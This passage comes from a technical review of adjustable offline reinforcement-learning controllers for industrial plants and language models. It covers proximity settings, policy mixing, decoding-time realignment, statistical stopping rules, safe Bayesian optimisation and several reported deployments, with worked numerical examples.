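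The choice of reference matters as much as the factor. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2025) applies the product formula to PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error on the system itself. Its reference policy ignores the state, so turning the control down to zero gives a controller that acts without any information about the machine. On two simple tasks, performance kept improving as the power, γ, increased to 20. On two complex simulated robots, the best values were between about 1.1 and 1.2, and at 1.3 performance dropped sharply on the harder tasks. Such a narrow useful range would make the control hard to set by hand.

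### Steering a policy that nobody may retrain

Sometimes a plant has already approved a policy when its goals change, and retraining would mean repeating the approval. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, leave such a policy frozen and mix it with a second policy, trained on the same records, that takes the new goal as an input:

mixture(a | s) ∝ frozen(a | s)^α × goal policy(a | s)^(1 − α).

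This is the product formula with the frozen policy as the reference, f equal to the ratio of the two probabilities, and w = 1 − α. At α = 1 the result is the frozen policy alone, so raising α has the opposite effect to raising λ.

Both policies are normal distributions over actions, and the mixture's mean is a weighted average of their means. The weights depend on α and on how narrow each distribution is. Suppose the frozen policy's change to gain has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the goal policy's has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At α = 0.5, the mixture's mean change is only 0.1, because the frozen policy's distribution is much narrower. The mean change reaches 0.5 when α is 0.1.

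Hossain and colleagues show that an apparently different method gives the same result. That method favors actions that are probable under the goal policy, with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the frozen policy. If β = α/(1 − α), the two methods have the same average action and their spreads differ only by a constant factor, so they are the same controller whenever the machine carries out the average action. An α of 0.5 corresponds to β = 1, and 0.9 to β = 9.

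The main experiment covered four sets of simulated robot records and three goals, which emphasised speed, efficiency or a balance of the two. The best mixing method and setting improved performance in four of the 12 combinations, left it about the same in five and hurt it in three. The gains ranged from 55 to 144 points. The losses, all with the speed goal, were 291, 878 and 2,030 points.

Even this split overstates the benefit of mixing, because it uses the best setting chosen in hindsight. With α fixed at 0.5, the mixture beat the frozen policy in only two of the 12 combinations, and its average return was 1,036, compared with 1,507 for the frozen policy.

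Mixing harmed good policies most. For three robots, Hossain and colleagues trained the frozen policy on "medium-expert" records, which include runs by an expert controller. At α = 0.9, the mixture did worse than the frozen policy in all nine combinations of robot and goal. They write that this happened at every α, but their detailed results show one exception at each lower setting: a tie at 0.3 and an improvement at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. These comparisons use the original reward, so some of the loss under the efficiency goal may come from the change of goal. That can't explain why a two-legged robot's return fell from 4,920 to 78 under the speed goal at α = 0.9.

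Hossain and colleagues say such losses occur because an expert policy leaves little room for improvement and small disturbances can make the robot fall. The weighting might also contribute. If the goal policy's standard deviation were a tenth of the frozen policy's, a mixture at α = 0.9 would move 92 percent of the way to the goal policy. An operator would probably misread 0.9 as "nearly the approved policy". Mixing can change the controller's behaviour even when the approved network is unchanged, so the plant should approve the mixture as a new controller.

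The weighting helps when the goal policy is both bad and uncertain. With a random goal policy, the mixture scored about 1,500, close to the frozen policy's 1,410, while a plain average of the two policies scored 164. However, mixing gives no protection when the goal policy is bad but confident. When Hossain and colleagues added noise to a trained goal policy's parameters, the mixture scored only 640.

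They also propose choosing α automatically. The user sets a limit on the average KL divergence from the frozen policy, and a selector picks an α that stays within it. On one robot with the speed goal, it worked as follows:

| KL budget | Chosen α | Actual KL | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 1 | 0 | 5.434 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 5.443 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 5.451 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 5.454 |
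| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 5.464 |

Hossain and colleagues describe these choices as near the best available. However, the best and worst choices differ in return by about half a percent, so no choice could have been far off, and the choice made under the tightest budget achieved less than a third of the possible gain. The returns are also estimates from a learned critic, not results from actual runs.

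A KL budget at least specifies how far the policy may depart from the frozen policy, which α doesn't. But someone still has to choose the budget, and how large a change in action it allows depends on how much the frozen policy's actions vary. Shifting the average action by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.5 if both policies have a standard deviation of 0.1, but 2 if both have a standard deviation of 0.05.

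### The same control in language models

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers usually train it first on example responses, which gives the reference model. To get the aligned model, they train it further to earn a reward based on human preferences, with a KL penalty that keeps it near the reference. The model can exploit flaws in the reward if this penalty is too weak, and barely changes if it is too strong.

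Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that the ideal models for all penalty strengths are mixtures of the same two ingredients:

realigned(y) ∝ reference(y) × (aligned(y) / reference(y))^λ,

where y is a whole response. If the aligned model was trained with penalty weight β, the mixture is the ideal model for β/λ. Here λ = 1 means the aligned model, and free optimisation would need an infinite λ.

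Suppose the reference model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and the aligned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. At λ = 0.5, the formula gives √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63 and √(0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.32, which become 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling. At λ = 2, it gives 0.8²/0.5 = 1.28 and 0.2²/0.5 = 0.08, or about 0.94 and 0.06 after rescaling. The first token is 2 times as likely as the second at λ = 0.5, 4 times at λ = 1 and 16 times at λ = 2.

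The theorem applies to whole responses, but there are far too many to rescale. Liu, Guo and colleagues instead apply the formula to each token, which is an approximation because it ignores how each choice affects later tokens. They checked the approximation on a summarising task by comparing the mixtures with models retrained at several penalty strengths. The two performed similarly, even at λ above 1, and both sets of results indicated that the original penalty had been too strong.

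Very high values of λ made the output worse. Asked how to make a fake credit card, a chat model gave instructions at λ = 0 and advised against it at λ = 1, but at λ = 10 its warning began to lose coherence. When the model had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose, it invented content at low values and copied the list word for word at high ones. The credit-card example also shows that λ = 0 is only as safe as the reference. On the turbine, that setting restores the operators' habits, but here it removes the training that discouraged harmful answers.

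Running two models takes about twice the time and memory per token. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore suggest using the control only to find a promising λ, then retraining once at that strength.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to reduce the computation or memory that mixing requires. The first trains a single model to reproduce the mixture at a chosen λ, so it runs at normal speed but the user can no longer adjust λ. The second keeps λ adjustable by adding a copy of the model's bottom layer and training only that copy. Each input passes through both the original layer and the copy, then through the same remaining layers, and λ sets the mix of the two outputs. This avoids storing a second full model, but the system must still store intermediate results for both paths and generates text more slowly.

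Zhu and colleagues used the second method to shift a model between long and short reasoning. Most of the change happened around λ = 0.5. In a test of one 7-billion-parameter chat model, raising λ from 1 to 2 increased the score for first replies from 8.21 to 8.51 out of 10 but reduced the score for follow-up replies from 6.70 to 5.58. A user who judged λ by first replies alone would have chosen a worse setting for longer conversations.

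### Switching instead of blending

Blending can produce an action that neither policy would choose. In the earlier example of two shifts that moved gain in opposite directions, an average of their actions left gain alone. Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by choosing between an optimised policy and a clone at every step. Ten critics estimate the value of each policy's action. The controller takes the optimised action if

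median estimate − penalty × disagreement between critics

is at least as high as the median estimate for the clone's action. If the medians are 12 and 10 and the disagreement is 1.5, the controller takes the optimised action with a penalty of 1 and the clone's action with a penalty of 2. A formula sets the penalty from the records, and raises it when the recorded runs all had similar returns.

Switching scored 105 on expert records for a two-legged robot, compared with 27 for the optimised policy alone and 108 for the clone. In one maze, the optimised policy scored 8 and the clone 0, but switching scored 63. On expert records for a one-legged robot, switching scored only 38, while the clone alone scored 111. Neggatu and colleagues explain that the narrow records made the critics overconfident, so disagreement among them gave too little warning.

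An engineer could let the user set the penalty, although Neggatu and colleagues didn't test this. Even a very high penalty has no effect where all ten critics agree on a wrong value, so the control would need a separate setting that always selects the clone.

*ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) also lets the correction depend on the state. It steers a robot trained by imitation back towards demonstrated behaviour only when the robot has drifted far enough to need help but not so far that the model's predictions become unreliable. A turbine's builder could use similar limits to switch off guidance in unfamiliar conditions, whatever value the user had chosen.

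### Storage, end points and equal steps

The methods differ in what a plant has to keep and in what it gets at each end of the range.

| Method | What it stores | Closest to the reference | Furthest from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFGRL | One flow network | Clone of the records | No natural limit; eventually diverges |
| Critic guidance | Clone and critic | Clone of the records | No natural limit; follows the critic's errors |
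| Policy gradient guidance | One network | Policy that ignores the state | No natural limit |
| Mixing with a frozen policy | Frozen policy and goal policy | The approved policy, exactly | The goal policy |
| Decoding-time realignment | Two full models | The reference model, exactly | Aligned model at λ = 1; may become incoherent far above it |
| Added layer | One model with an extra layer | The original model, exactly | Tuned version at λ = 1; no natural limit above it |
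| Policy switching | Two policies and ten critics | Clone, if the builder adds an override | Whichever action has the higher estimated value |

Mixing with a frozen policy and decoding-time realignment have the best-defined endpoints, because an engineer can test both policies separately before combining them. The two-legged robot collapsed at α = 0.9, so testing the endpoints doesn't establish that the settings between them are safe. LION at least trained its policy at intermediate settings, but a mixture at α = 0.9 may never have run before the user selects it.

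Equal steps in any of these controls may produce unequal changes in behaviour. In the product formula, equal steps in w multiply the odds between two actions by the same factor. Suppose the operators chose the better of two actions 10 percent of the time, and f is 4 times as large for that action. As w goes from 0 to 5 in steps of 1, the probability of the better action is 10, 31, 64, 88, 97 and 99 percent, so the middle steps change it much more than the last ones. If the controller always takes the most probable action, it keeps taking the worse action in that state until w reaches about 1.6, then switches to the better one.

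A builder can also run the distance test described for LION on these methods and use the results to space the dial's marks so that each step adds the same distance from the reference. The actions then change more evenly, but the turbine's response may still be uneven, since a small extra change in velocity can be harmless at one setting and start a vibration at the next.

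## How a user moves the setting on a running system

However a builder makes a policy adjustable, someone still has to find a good value on the real machine. Swazinna and colleagues suggest starting from imitation and moving away from it in small steps, and they leave the details to the user. For a turbine, the full procedure might look like this:

1. Run the policy at λ = 0 and confirm that it behaves like the old controller.
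2. Write down the limits that no setting may break, such as a maximum vibration, and a stopping rule. The rule should say how many runs to make at each setting and how large a fall in return counts as a fall.
3. Raise λ by a small amount, such as 0.05.
4. Make the planned number of runs, watching the return and anything the reward leaves out.
5. If the return falls or the operator dislikes the behaviour, go back to the last acceptable value and stop. Otherwise, repeat from step 3.

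Comparing returns makes the check at λ = 0 slow. If returns vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10, it takes about 190 runs with each controller to measure the difference between their averages to within ±2. Comparing actions is much faster. If the old controller is a program, an engineer can feed both controllers the same sensor readings and compare their commands before the new policy controls anything. If people ran the turbine by hand, they can watch the policy's proposed actions on a screen and point out the ones they would not have taken. The runs at λ = 0 are still useful because they show how much returns vary when nobody changes the setting.

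The limits and the stopping rule need to be in place before λ rises, because someone who has already seen a tempting saving may excuse a bad reading. Some limits should also work without the operator. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a research factory's heating network. While the factory is in production, a rule-based controller takes over whenever a storage tank's temperature leaves the range from 45 to 85 °C, and the learned controller resumes once the temperature is back in range.

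### The procedure on three data sets

Swazinna and colleagues worked out the λ at which a strict version of the procedure would stop on three of their 16 industrial benchmark data sets. Their imaginary operator raises λ by 0.05 at a time until the return drops below the previous best or the old controller's return, then keeps the last value before the drop.

The same rule was applied to two other methods. For MOPO, the operator starts with a penalty weight of 2.5 and lowers it by 0.1 at a time. For RvS, the operator asks for a higher return at each step.

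| Records | LION: final λ | LION: return | MOPO: final weight | MOPO: return | RvS: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad controller, 40% random actions | 1.0 | −102.4 | 2.4 | −107.2 | −158.2 |
| Mediocre controller, no random actions | 0.2 | −70.8 | 2.4 | −87.8 | −86.6 |
| Optimised controller, 60% random actions | 0.35 | −58.9 | 2.5 | −72.4 | −61.9 |

LION ended with the best return each time. Its operator would have tried 21, 6 and 9 settings. MOPO's performance rose and fell from one setting to the next, which would have stopped its operator after two or three. Some of the MOPO settings its operator never reached beat every LION setting, so the table shows how easily an operator following the rule finds a good setting, not which method has the best one.

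The test is also small, because Swazinna and colleagues don't report the rule's results on the other 13 data sets. In 2023, they compared the same rule with automated searches on 19 data sets, and every search reached higher returns.

### What noise does to the stopping rule

On a real turbine, returns vary from run to run. Suppose each step of λ raises the average return by 2, and the standard deviation of a single run is 10. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 14, seven times the gain. An operator who tries two neighbouring settings once each will see the better setting return less about 44 percent of the time.

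Noise is a serious problem under the strict rule because one unlucky run ends the search. Even if every step up to λ = 1 is a real improvement, an operator who makes one run per setting has a 44 percent chance of stopping at λ = 0. The chance of reaching 0.10 is about 23 percent, and the chance of reaching 0.15 is about 8 percent. Noise can also carry the operator too far, since a step that makes the turbine worse by 2 has a 44 percent chance of looking like an improvement.

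More runs solve the problem, but it takes a lot of them. A common standard is to accept a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference where none exists, in either direction, and to want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The normal distribution gives 1.96 and 0.84 for these two requirements, so

runs per setting = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 2² ≈ 392.

Testing 21 settings this way takes 8,232 runs. If a run is 100 actions at five-second intervals, that is about 48 days of continuous operation. This is an underestimate because the formula assumes independent runs, and runs made on the same afternoon share the same weather and load.

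Larger steps need far fewer test runs, because the number of runs required falls with the square of the gain. If a step of 0.2 yields a gain of 8, the operator needs about 25 runs per setting. Six settings would then take 150 runs, or less than a day. But a large step may skip the best value or move the turbine into a regime where it behaves badly. The operator can avoid that risk by keeping the steps small and reducing the noise instead. If comparing runs at similar loads halves the standard deviation, 98 runs per setting are enough to detect a gain of 2.

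Ignoring small falls is a weaker solution. Suppose the operator makes one run per setting and stops only after a fall of more than 20. If a step really improves the turbine's performance by 2, the chance of stopping there drops from 44 to 6 percent. But the operator now also fails to stop 76 percent of the time after a step that makes performance worse by 10.

### Tests with a stated risk

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user state the acceptable risk directly. The user chooses a floor for performance, such as the old controller's return, and a probability δ, such as 5 percent. The algorithm then proposes a policy that falls below the floor with probability at most δ:

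1. Set aside a fifth of the recorded runs for the search and the rest for the test.
2. Use the smaller part to find one candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test.
3. Use the larger part to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return, by importance weighting.
4. If the bound is at or above the floor, propose the candidate. Otherwise, report "no solution found".

The algorithm tests only one candidate because each extra test adds another chance of a mistake. Testing two policies, each with a 5 percent risk of a mistake, can raise the total risk to 10 percent.

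One version also limits how far the candidate can move from the old policy by considering only mixtures that follow a new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. If the old policy takes an action 40 percent of the time and α is 0.5, the mixture takes it between 20 and 70 percent of the time. The algorithm chooses α, which is a proximity setting, by cross-validation on the records, so the user decides only how much performance to protect and at what risk. A plant manager can discuss those quantities more easily than a value such as λ = 0.35, which means little by itself.

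Finding a policy that passes the test takes data, and the amount depends on how the bound is calculated. Thomas and colleagues tested three methods on *mountain car*, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The strictest bound makes no simplifying assumptions about how returns vary, and needed 900 runs to find an improvement, or 400 with the limit on α. A bootstrap bound, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data, needed as few as 50. The bootstrap bound can exceed the stated risk, but it was safe in these tests. With every type of bound, bad policies passed less than 0.6 percent of the time on mountain car, and never in the other two problems tested.

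Where a predictable old controller rules out importance weighting, an operator who has already run the turbine at a new λ can calculate the bound directly from those runs. For a reasonably large number of runs n and a risk of 5 percent, it is approximately

average return − 1.645 × standard deviation / √n.

In the example with a gain of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, about 155 runs at the new setting give an 80 percent chance of showing that it beats the old controller. This is fewer than 392 partly because the calculation assumes that the old controller's average is already known from long records, so only the new setting needs testing.

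Testing at every step of λ brings back the problem of repeated tests. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the limit on total risk over any number of rounds. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ for k rounds. With 20 steps and δ = 5 percent, that limit is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. To keep the total risk at 5 percent, the operator has to test each step at 0.25 percent, which takes about 333 runs per step.

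The test needs far fewer runs when the floor is lower. If the owner can tolerate a setting up to 3 worse than the old controller, about 53 runs per step are enough. The owner's tolerance for loss therefore affects the number of runs more than any statistical refinement does.

Thomas and colleagues' original algorithm tests a policy before anyone uses it, but a test on live runs requires the turbine to run at the new λ, so the operator still needs hard limits during those runs.

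*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a method for choosing between two actions. The new policy can abstain in uncertain cases, and the old policy then decides. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method adopted a policy worse than the old one at most 5 percent of the time.

### Problems that more runs don't solve

Some effects of a setting appear only after the operator has switched to another one. In the factory heating network, a controller can run down the heat store during one setting's trial, so that its costs look low and the cost of refilling the store is counted against the next setting. This may be happening if the return keeps drifting while λ stays the same, or if it depends on which setting came before. Ignoring the first readings after each change helps, as does making each trial long enough to cover a full cycle of operation. For the heating network,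 a full cycle is about a week, because electricity prices follow a daily pattern and demand differs between weekdays and weekends.

Wear takes longer to appear than any reasonable trial lasts, but operators can often monitor a cause of it. For example, the heating network includes two gas-burning units that produce both heat and electricity. Their manufacturer specifies an average running time of at least three hours because frequent starts wear them out. An operator can count starts within a day.

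Longer trials create a different problem because the weather changes during them. Testing 21 settings for a week each takes almost five months. If an operator raised λ every week from August to December, a cooling plant would probably use less energy at each step, regardless of λ's effect. The operator can check for this by returning to an earlier setting and seeing whether it gives the same result.

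Alternating between settings makes it fairer to compare them, because both then face similar conditions. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) switched daily between a learned controller and the conventional one in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Daily switching works less well if heat stored on one day affects the next. A plant with several similar machines can instead run different settings side by side.

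A λ value is good only for the conditions in which the operator tested it. A value chosen at moderate load may be too high at full load, and the machine changes as it ages or as engineers replace parts. If the builder retrains the policy to account for these changes, the operator should start again from λ = 0.

A second peak, like the one on the simulated robot Walker2D, is harder to notice because an operator who stops at the first drop never collects the data that would reveal it. The operator can only check for one by moving the setting a few steps past the drop, which is reasonable if the drop was mild and no limit is close. An operator who strongly dislikes what the turbine is doing should not go further, even though performance might improve again.

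Lowering λ changes how the policy behaves, but it can't repair the machine. If a bearing cracks at λ = 0.6, it is still cracked after the operator goes back to 0.5. A sign of such damage is that the return stays below its earlier level after the operator restores the earlier setting. Even an undamaged turbine may now be in a condition that the operators never met, and the policy at λ = 0, which learned by imitating them, may handle it badly. In that case, switching to a conventional controller or shutting the turbine down is safer than lowering λ.

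### What people controlled in real deployments

None of the industrial controllers described here let operators adjust λ. People instead kept control by limiting how much equipment the policy ran, approving its actions, or keeping the old controller ready to take over.

The 2024 data-centre trial by Zhan, Zhu and colleagues used a staged rollout. The policy sent new fan speeds and valve positions to the cooling units every five minutes, without waiting for approval. At first, the data centre's operator allowed the policy to control only four units in each of two server rooms. After those tests went well, the researchers moved on to six units and then to all of them. The next table shows the energy used by the cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by the servers.

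| Units under the learned policy | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
| 4 | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| 6 | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| All (11 in room A, 10 in room B) | 3.40% | 4.85% |

The tests in which the policy controlled no units or four units took place in May, those with six in September, and those with all units in late October and November, so part of the improvement could reflect the season. But at similar server loads, cooling energy was also clearly lower in the hours just after the policy took over all the units than in the hours just before. In a separate test in room B, the policy ran four units for two weeks and the old controllers ran them for the next two. Cooling used less energy under the policy at every level of server load.

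This policy had a proximity setting, a weight α that balanced estimated value against imitation. The researchers tuned it themselves by training policies with values between 2.5 and 10, then used off-policy evaluation and inspected the proposed actions to choose which policies to deploy. Raising α within reason saved somewhat more energy. The operator limited risk differently than in LION, by letting the policy depart from past behaviour by a fixed amount but at first only on a few machines, with the others still under conventional control. A plant could combine the two approaches by raising λ on one turbine while keeping the rest at a proven value.

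Detailed results like these are valuable because savings reported in this field have been disputed. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Google's 2016 report of a 40 percent cut in cooling energy later drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

Luo and colleagues built on Google's earlier system to run the cooling plants of a university and of a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. Their controller learned from past operating data, but it wasn't a purely offline policy because it also retrained every day and sometimes tried actions to gain information. Each site's own control system checked every action, could change unsafe ones, and could switch back to the conventional controller. Energy use fell by about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other.

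Luo and colleagues also found it very hard to get specific penalty values for small violations of some operating limits, even though these violations were acceptable. They instead made the controller reject any action it predicted would break a limit, and adjusted it by hand when that wasn't enough. Their difficulty in getting penalty values supports the earlier argument that users may recognise an acceptable result more easily than they can specify weights.

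An older system, *DeepThermal*, only recommended changes, and operators decided whether to make each one themselves. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained its policies on one to two years of records from coal-fired power stations and installed them at four sites in China. A screen showed the current value of each control next to the recommended one, with large differences in red and medium ones in yellow, so operators with dozens of controls to watch could concentrate on the largest differences.

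In six tests at two of the stations, each lasting about one to two hours, combustion efficiency peaked at 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value. Zhan and colleagues estimate that half a point saves a large generating unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But efficiency readings fluctuate, so the highest reading in an hour would usually be above the first even if nobody had changed anything. The tests also had no comparison period in which the operators ignored the advice. Other measurements, such as a lower exhaust temperature, suggest that combustion did improve, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

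DeepThermal's closest equivalent to λ is a threshold for how familiar simulated experience must be to be trusted. A higher threshold keeps the policy closer to the records. Zhan and colleagues give the values they tried on simulated robots, but they don't report which value the power stations used or who chose it. They do say that experts' opinions determined the weights on the safety limits. Operators could reject any recommendation, but the paper describes no way for them to make the policy as a whole more cautious.

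*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) covers two more deployments that began with recorded data. One controlled the acidity of open tanks for growing algae and similar organisms, and the other controlled temperatures in an industrial distillation column. Both policies continued to learn on the live system, and the one for the tanks did so daily. This makes the user's job harder in one respect, because a policy the user has come to trust may behave differently after the next update.

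Published deployments are more likely to be successes than failures, which makes the factory heating network a useful exception. Its controller learned in a simulator rather than from records, so it had no past behaviour to stay close to. It beat the rule-based controller in simulation, but over three days on the real system it cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.3 for the rules. The simulated savings did not appear in that trial, though it was too short to show which controller is better in the long run. Lademann and colleagues add that operators may be reluctant to accept even a controller that performs well if it behaves too differently from the ones they know.

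## Letting an algorithm search for the setting on a running system

Swazinna and colleagues added their autopilot to LION because an operator with twenty turbines can't spend weeks trying values of λ on each one. The combination, AutoLION, uses the same adjustable policy and training method as LION. Unless the user takes over, a search program tries values of λ on the running system, records the return from each and selects one.

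### Four measures and seven searches

A plant that will run for ten years can afford a few bad days at the start. A plant whose operators already distrust the new controller probably can't. Because priorities differ, Swazinna and colleagues judge a search by four measures:

- *Final return* is the return at the λ that the search ends up choosing.
- *Return under a budget* is the best return it can find in a limited number of trials.
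- *Regret against past behaviour* is the average amount by which the trials fall short of the old controller's return.
- *Regret against the best setting* is the average amount by which they fall short of the return at the best λ.

They compared seven strategies:

- The *cautious stepwise rule*, which they had first proposed for users, raises λ from 0 and stops as soon as the return falls.
- The *relaxed stepwise rule* keeps going until the return drops below the old controller's, then goes back to the best λ it has seen.
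- The *greedy* search starts at λ = 1 and works downwards, which saves time if the policy copes well with unfamiliar conditions.
- The *one-shot* search fixes all its trial values in advance, spread across the range, and keeps the best.
- *Particle swarm optimisation* moves a group of candidate values around the range, drawing each towards the good values that it and its neighbours have found.
- *Differential evolution* also keeps a group of candidates, but creates new ones by combining old ones and keeps those that do better.
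- *NGOpt* is a program that picks an optimisation method to suit the problem.

Suppose a turbine's return, measured without noise, is 10, 12, 11, 14, 9 and 3 at λ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Three of the strategies would behave as follows.

| Strategy | Values tried | Final return | Best in three trials | Regret against past behaviour | Regret against the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
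| Cautious stepwise | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Relaxed stepwise | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 14 | 12 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| One-shot | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 14 | 14 | 2.3 | 4.3 |

The one-shot search earns 29 over its three trials, compared with 33 for the cautious rule, because of the bad run at λ = 1. Its final setting then earns 2 more per run than the cautious rule's, so it catches up after two more runs. This makes the one-shot search worthwhile unless the bad run damages the machine.

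### What the autopilot found

Swazinna and colleagues tested the strategies on 19 data sets, 16 from the industrial benchmark and three from simulated robots. The cautious rule had very low regret relative to past behaviour but the lowest final return. The relaxed rule also kept this regret close to zero, and its final returns almost matched the best strategy's. Its regret relative to the best setting was also mostly lower than the cautious rule's.

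The ranking changed when trials were limited. The relaxed rule and the greedy search both lost a lot of performance, since each may have to cross most of the range before it reaches a good value. The one-shot search lost little and did best. Differential evolution was a reasonable compromise and had the lowest regret of the seven strategies, measured against the best setting. Particle swarm optimisation and NGOpt reached similar returns but had more regret. The scores were normalised within each data set, so they show which strategy did better but not how much energy or wear a plant would save.

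A user who follows the cautious rule by hand therefore probably gives up performance for very little extra protection. The relaxed rule is no harder to follow, since it requires only a reliable average for the old controller, which long records can supply.

The relaxed rule is also less sensitive to noise. In the earlier example, each step of 0.05 adds 2 to the average return, and single runs have a standard deviation of 10. With one run per setting, an operator has about an 8 percent chance of reaching λ = 0.15 under the cautious rule. The chance is about 28 percent under the relaxed rule, because the operator compares each run with a fixed average instead of another noisy run. As λ rises, the chance of a false alarm falls from 42 percent at λ = 0.05 to about 2 percent at λ = 0.5, where the policy's average return is 20 higher than the old controller's.

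The operator should still repeat the most promising settings before choosing, because the highest of many single readings is often highest only by chance. The relaxed rule also keeps searching despite drops in return that would have stopped the cautious rule, so firm limits on speed, vibration and temperature matter more.

A user with only a few trials could spread them out, as the one-shot search does. On a real turbine, it would be sensible to spread them below a cap, because otherwise one of the first trials may be close to free optimisation.

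### Bandits and distractor policies

A *bandit* algorithm is designed for noisy trials. It is named after slot machines because it treats each setting as an arm with an unknown average payout and has to decide which arm to pull next.

Jackson and colleagues use a bandit to measure how much live tuning an offline method needs. For each method and data set, they trained 20 policies with different settings and recorded each policy's return over many runs. They then simulated tuning 500 times, each time drawing eight of the policies and letting the bandit choose among them. Each pull gave the return of a single run. Earlier comparisons often assumed that one trial gives a policy's true average return, which makes tuning seem to need far fewer trials than it does.

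Their bandit uses an *upper confidence bound*, which is a setting's average return plus a bonus for uncertainty. For returns scaled between 0 and 1, the standard bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of runs so far and n is the number at that setting.

| λ | Runs | Average return | Bonus | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 1.72 |
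| 0.8 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 2.02 |

The bandit tries λ = 0.8 next, although it has the lowest average, because two runs are too few to estimate that average reliably. If the next run returns 0.2, the average at 0.8 drops to 0.40 and the upper bound to 1.66. The bound at 0.5 is now 1.75, so the bandit moves there. It wastes few runs on bad settings in the long term, but an operator would worry about it deliberately trying uncertain settings.

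More trials did not always improve the choice. With ReBRAC policies for the hopping robot, the true performance of the policy the bandit ranked highest fell for a while before recovering. Jackson and colleagues traced the dip to *distractor policies*, which have lower average performance than the best policies but higher peak performance.

Suppose a steady policy always returns 10, and a distractor returns 14 in 30 percent of runs and 4 in the rest, for an average of 7. After one run of each, the distractor looks better 30 percent of the time. With seven distractors and one steady policy, the chance that at least one distractor looks better is 92 percent. The first round of trials is the most misleading, and adding candidates makes it worse, as Jackson and colleagues also found. Averaging over more runs solves the problem. After 20 runs each, a given distractor would overtake the steady policy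 less than 1 percent of the time.

If an adjustable policy's performance changes smoothly with λ, runs at 0.45 and 0.55 also provide evidence about 0.5. A single excellent run at 0.5 is probably luck if the runs on either side are mediocre. A set of unrelated policies doesn't allow this check, and an ordinary bandit doesn't use it because it treats each arm separately.

### Trying only settings that should stay above a floor

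*Bayesian optimisation* uses results from neighbouring settings. It fits a curve to the results so far and predicts the return at every setting, with an uncertainty for each prediction. Ordinary versions are risky on real machines because the most informative trial is often far from the current controller. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) worked out that an ordinary version would have made their four-rotor drone unstable at the start.

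They used a modified form of an algorithm called SafeOpt. It works as follows:

1. Start from a setting known to be acceptable, and choose a floor that performance must not fall below.
2. For every setting, subtract two standard deviations from the predicted return. Allow only settings where the result is at or above the floor.
3. Among these, keep the settings that might be the best and those whose results might show that further settings are safe.
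4. Try the one with the most uncertain prediction, update the curve and return to step 2.

Applied to λ, with a floor of 8, one round might look like this.

| λ | Predicted return | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.5 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 12 | 1.0 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 13 | 2.0 | 9 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 14 | 3.5 | 7 | No |

SafeOpt tries 0.3, whereas a search based only on upper bounds would go straight to 0.4. If the result at 0.3 is close to 13, the prediction at 0.4 becomes more certain, and SafeOpt can try 0.4 once the standard deviation there falls to 3.

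Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two numbers in the drone's position controller, choosing from 10,000 combinations. None of the 30 test flights performed below the floor, and the final controller responded faster and more smoothly than the first. The floor had to be lower than the first controller's performance, because otherwise the algorithm couldn't have classed any neighbouring setting as safe. An owner who will accept no loss in performance therefore can't use the method. The method can also miss a second peak, like the one on the simulated robot Walker2D, if the settings between the peaks perform below the floor.

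The safety guarantee depends on how wide the uncertainty bands are. The right width depends on a mathematical measure of how complicated the true curve is, which people tuning real machines are unlikely to know. Programmers therefore tend to use a fixed number of standard deviations, such as two, and lose the guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested this shortcut by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated curve. In 2,862 of the runs, it tried at least one setting below the floor. This shows that the shortcut can fail badly, though the failure rate may not apply to other problems because the test used a single artificial curve with a floor not far below its average.

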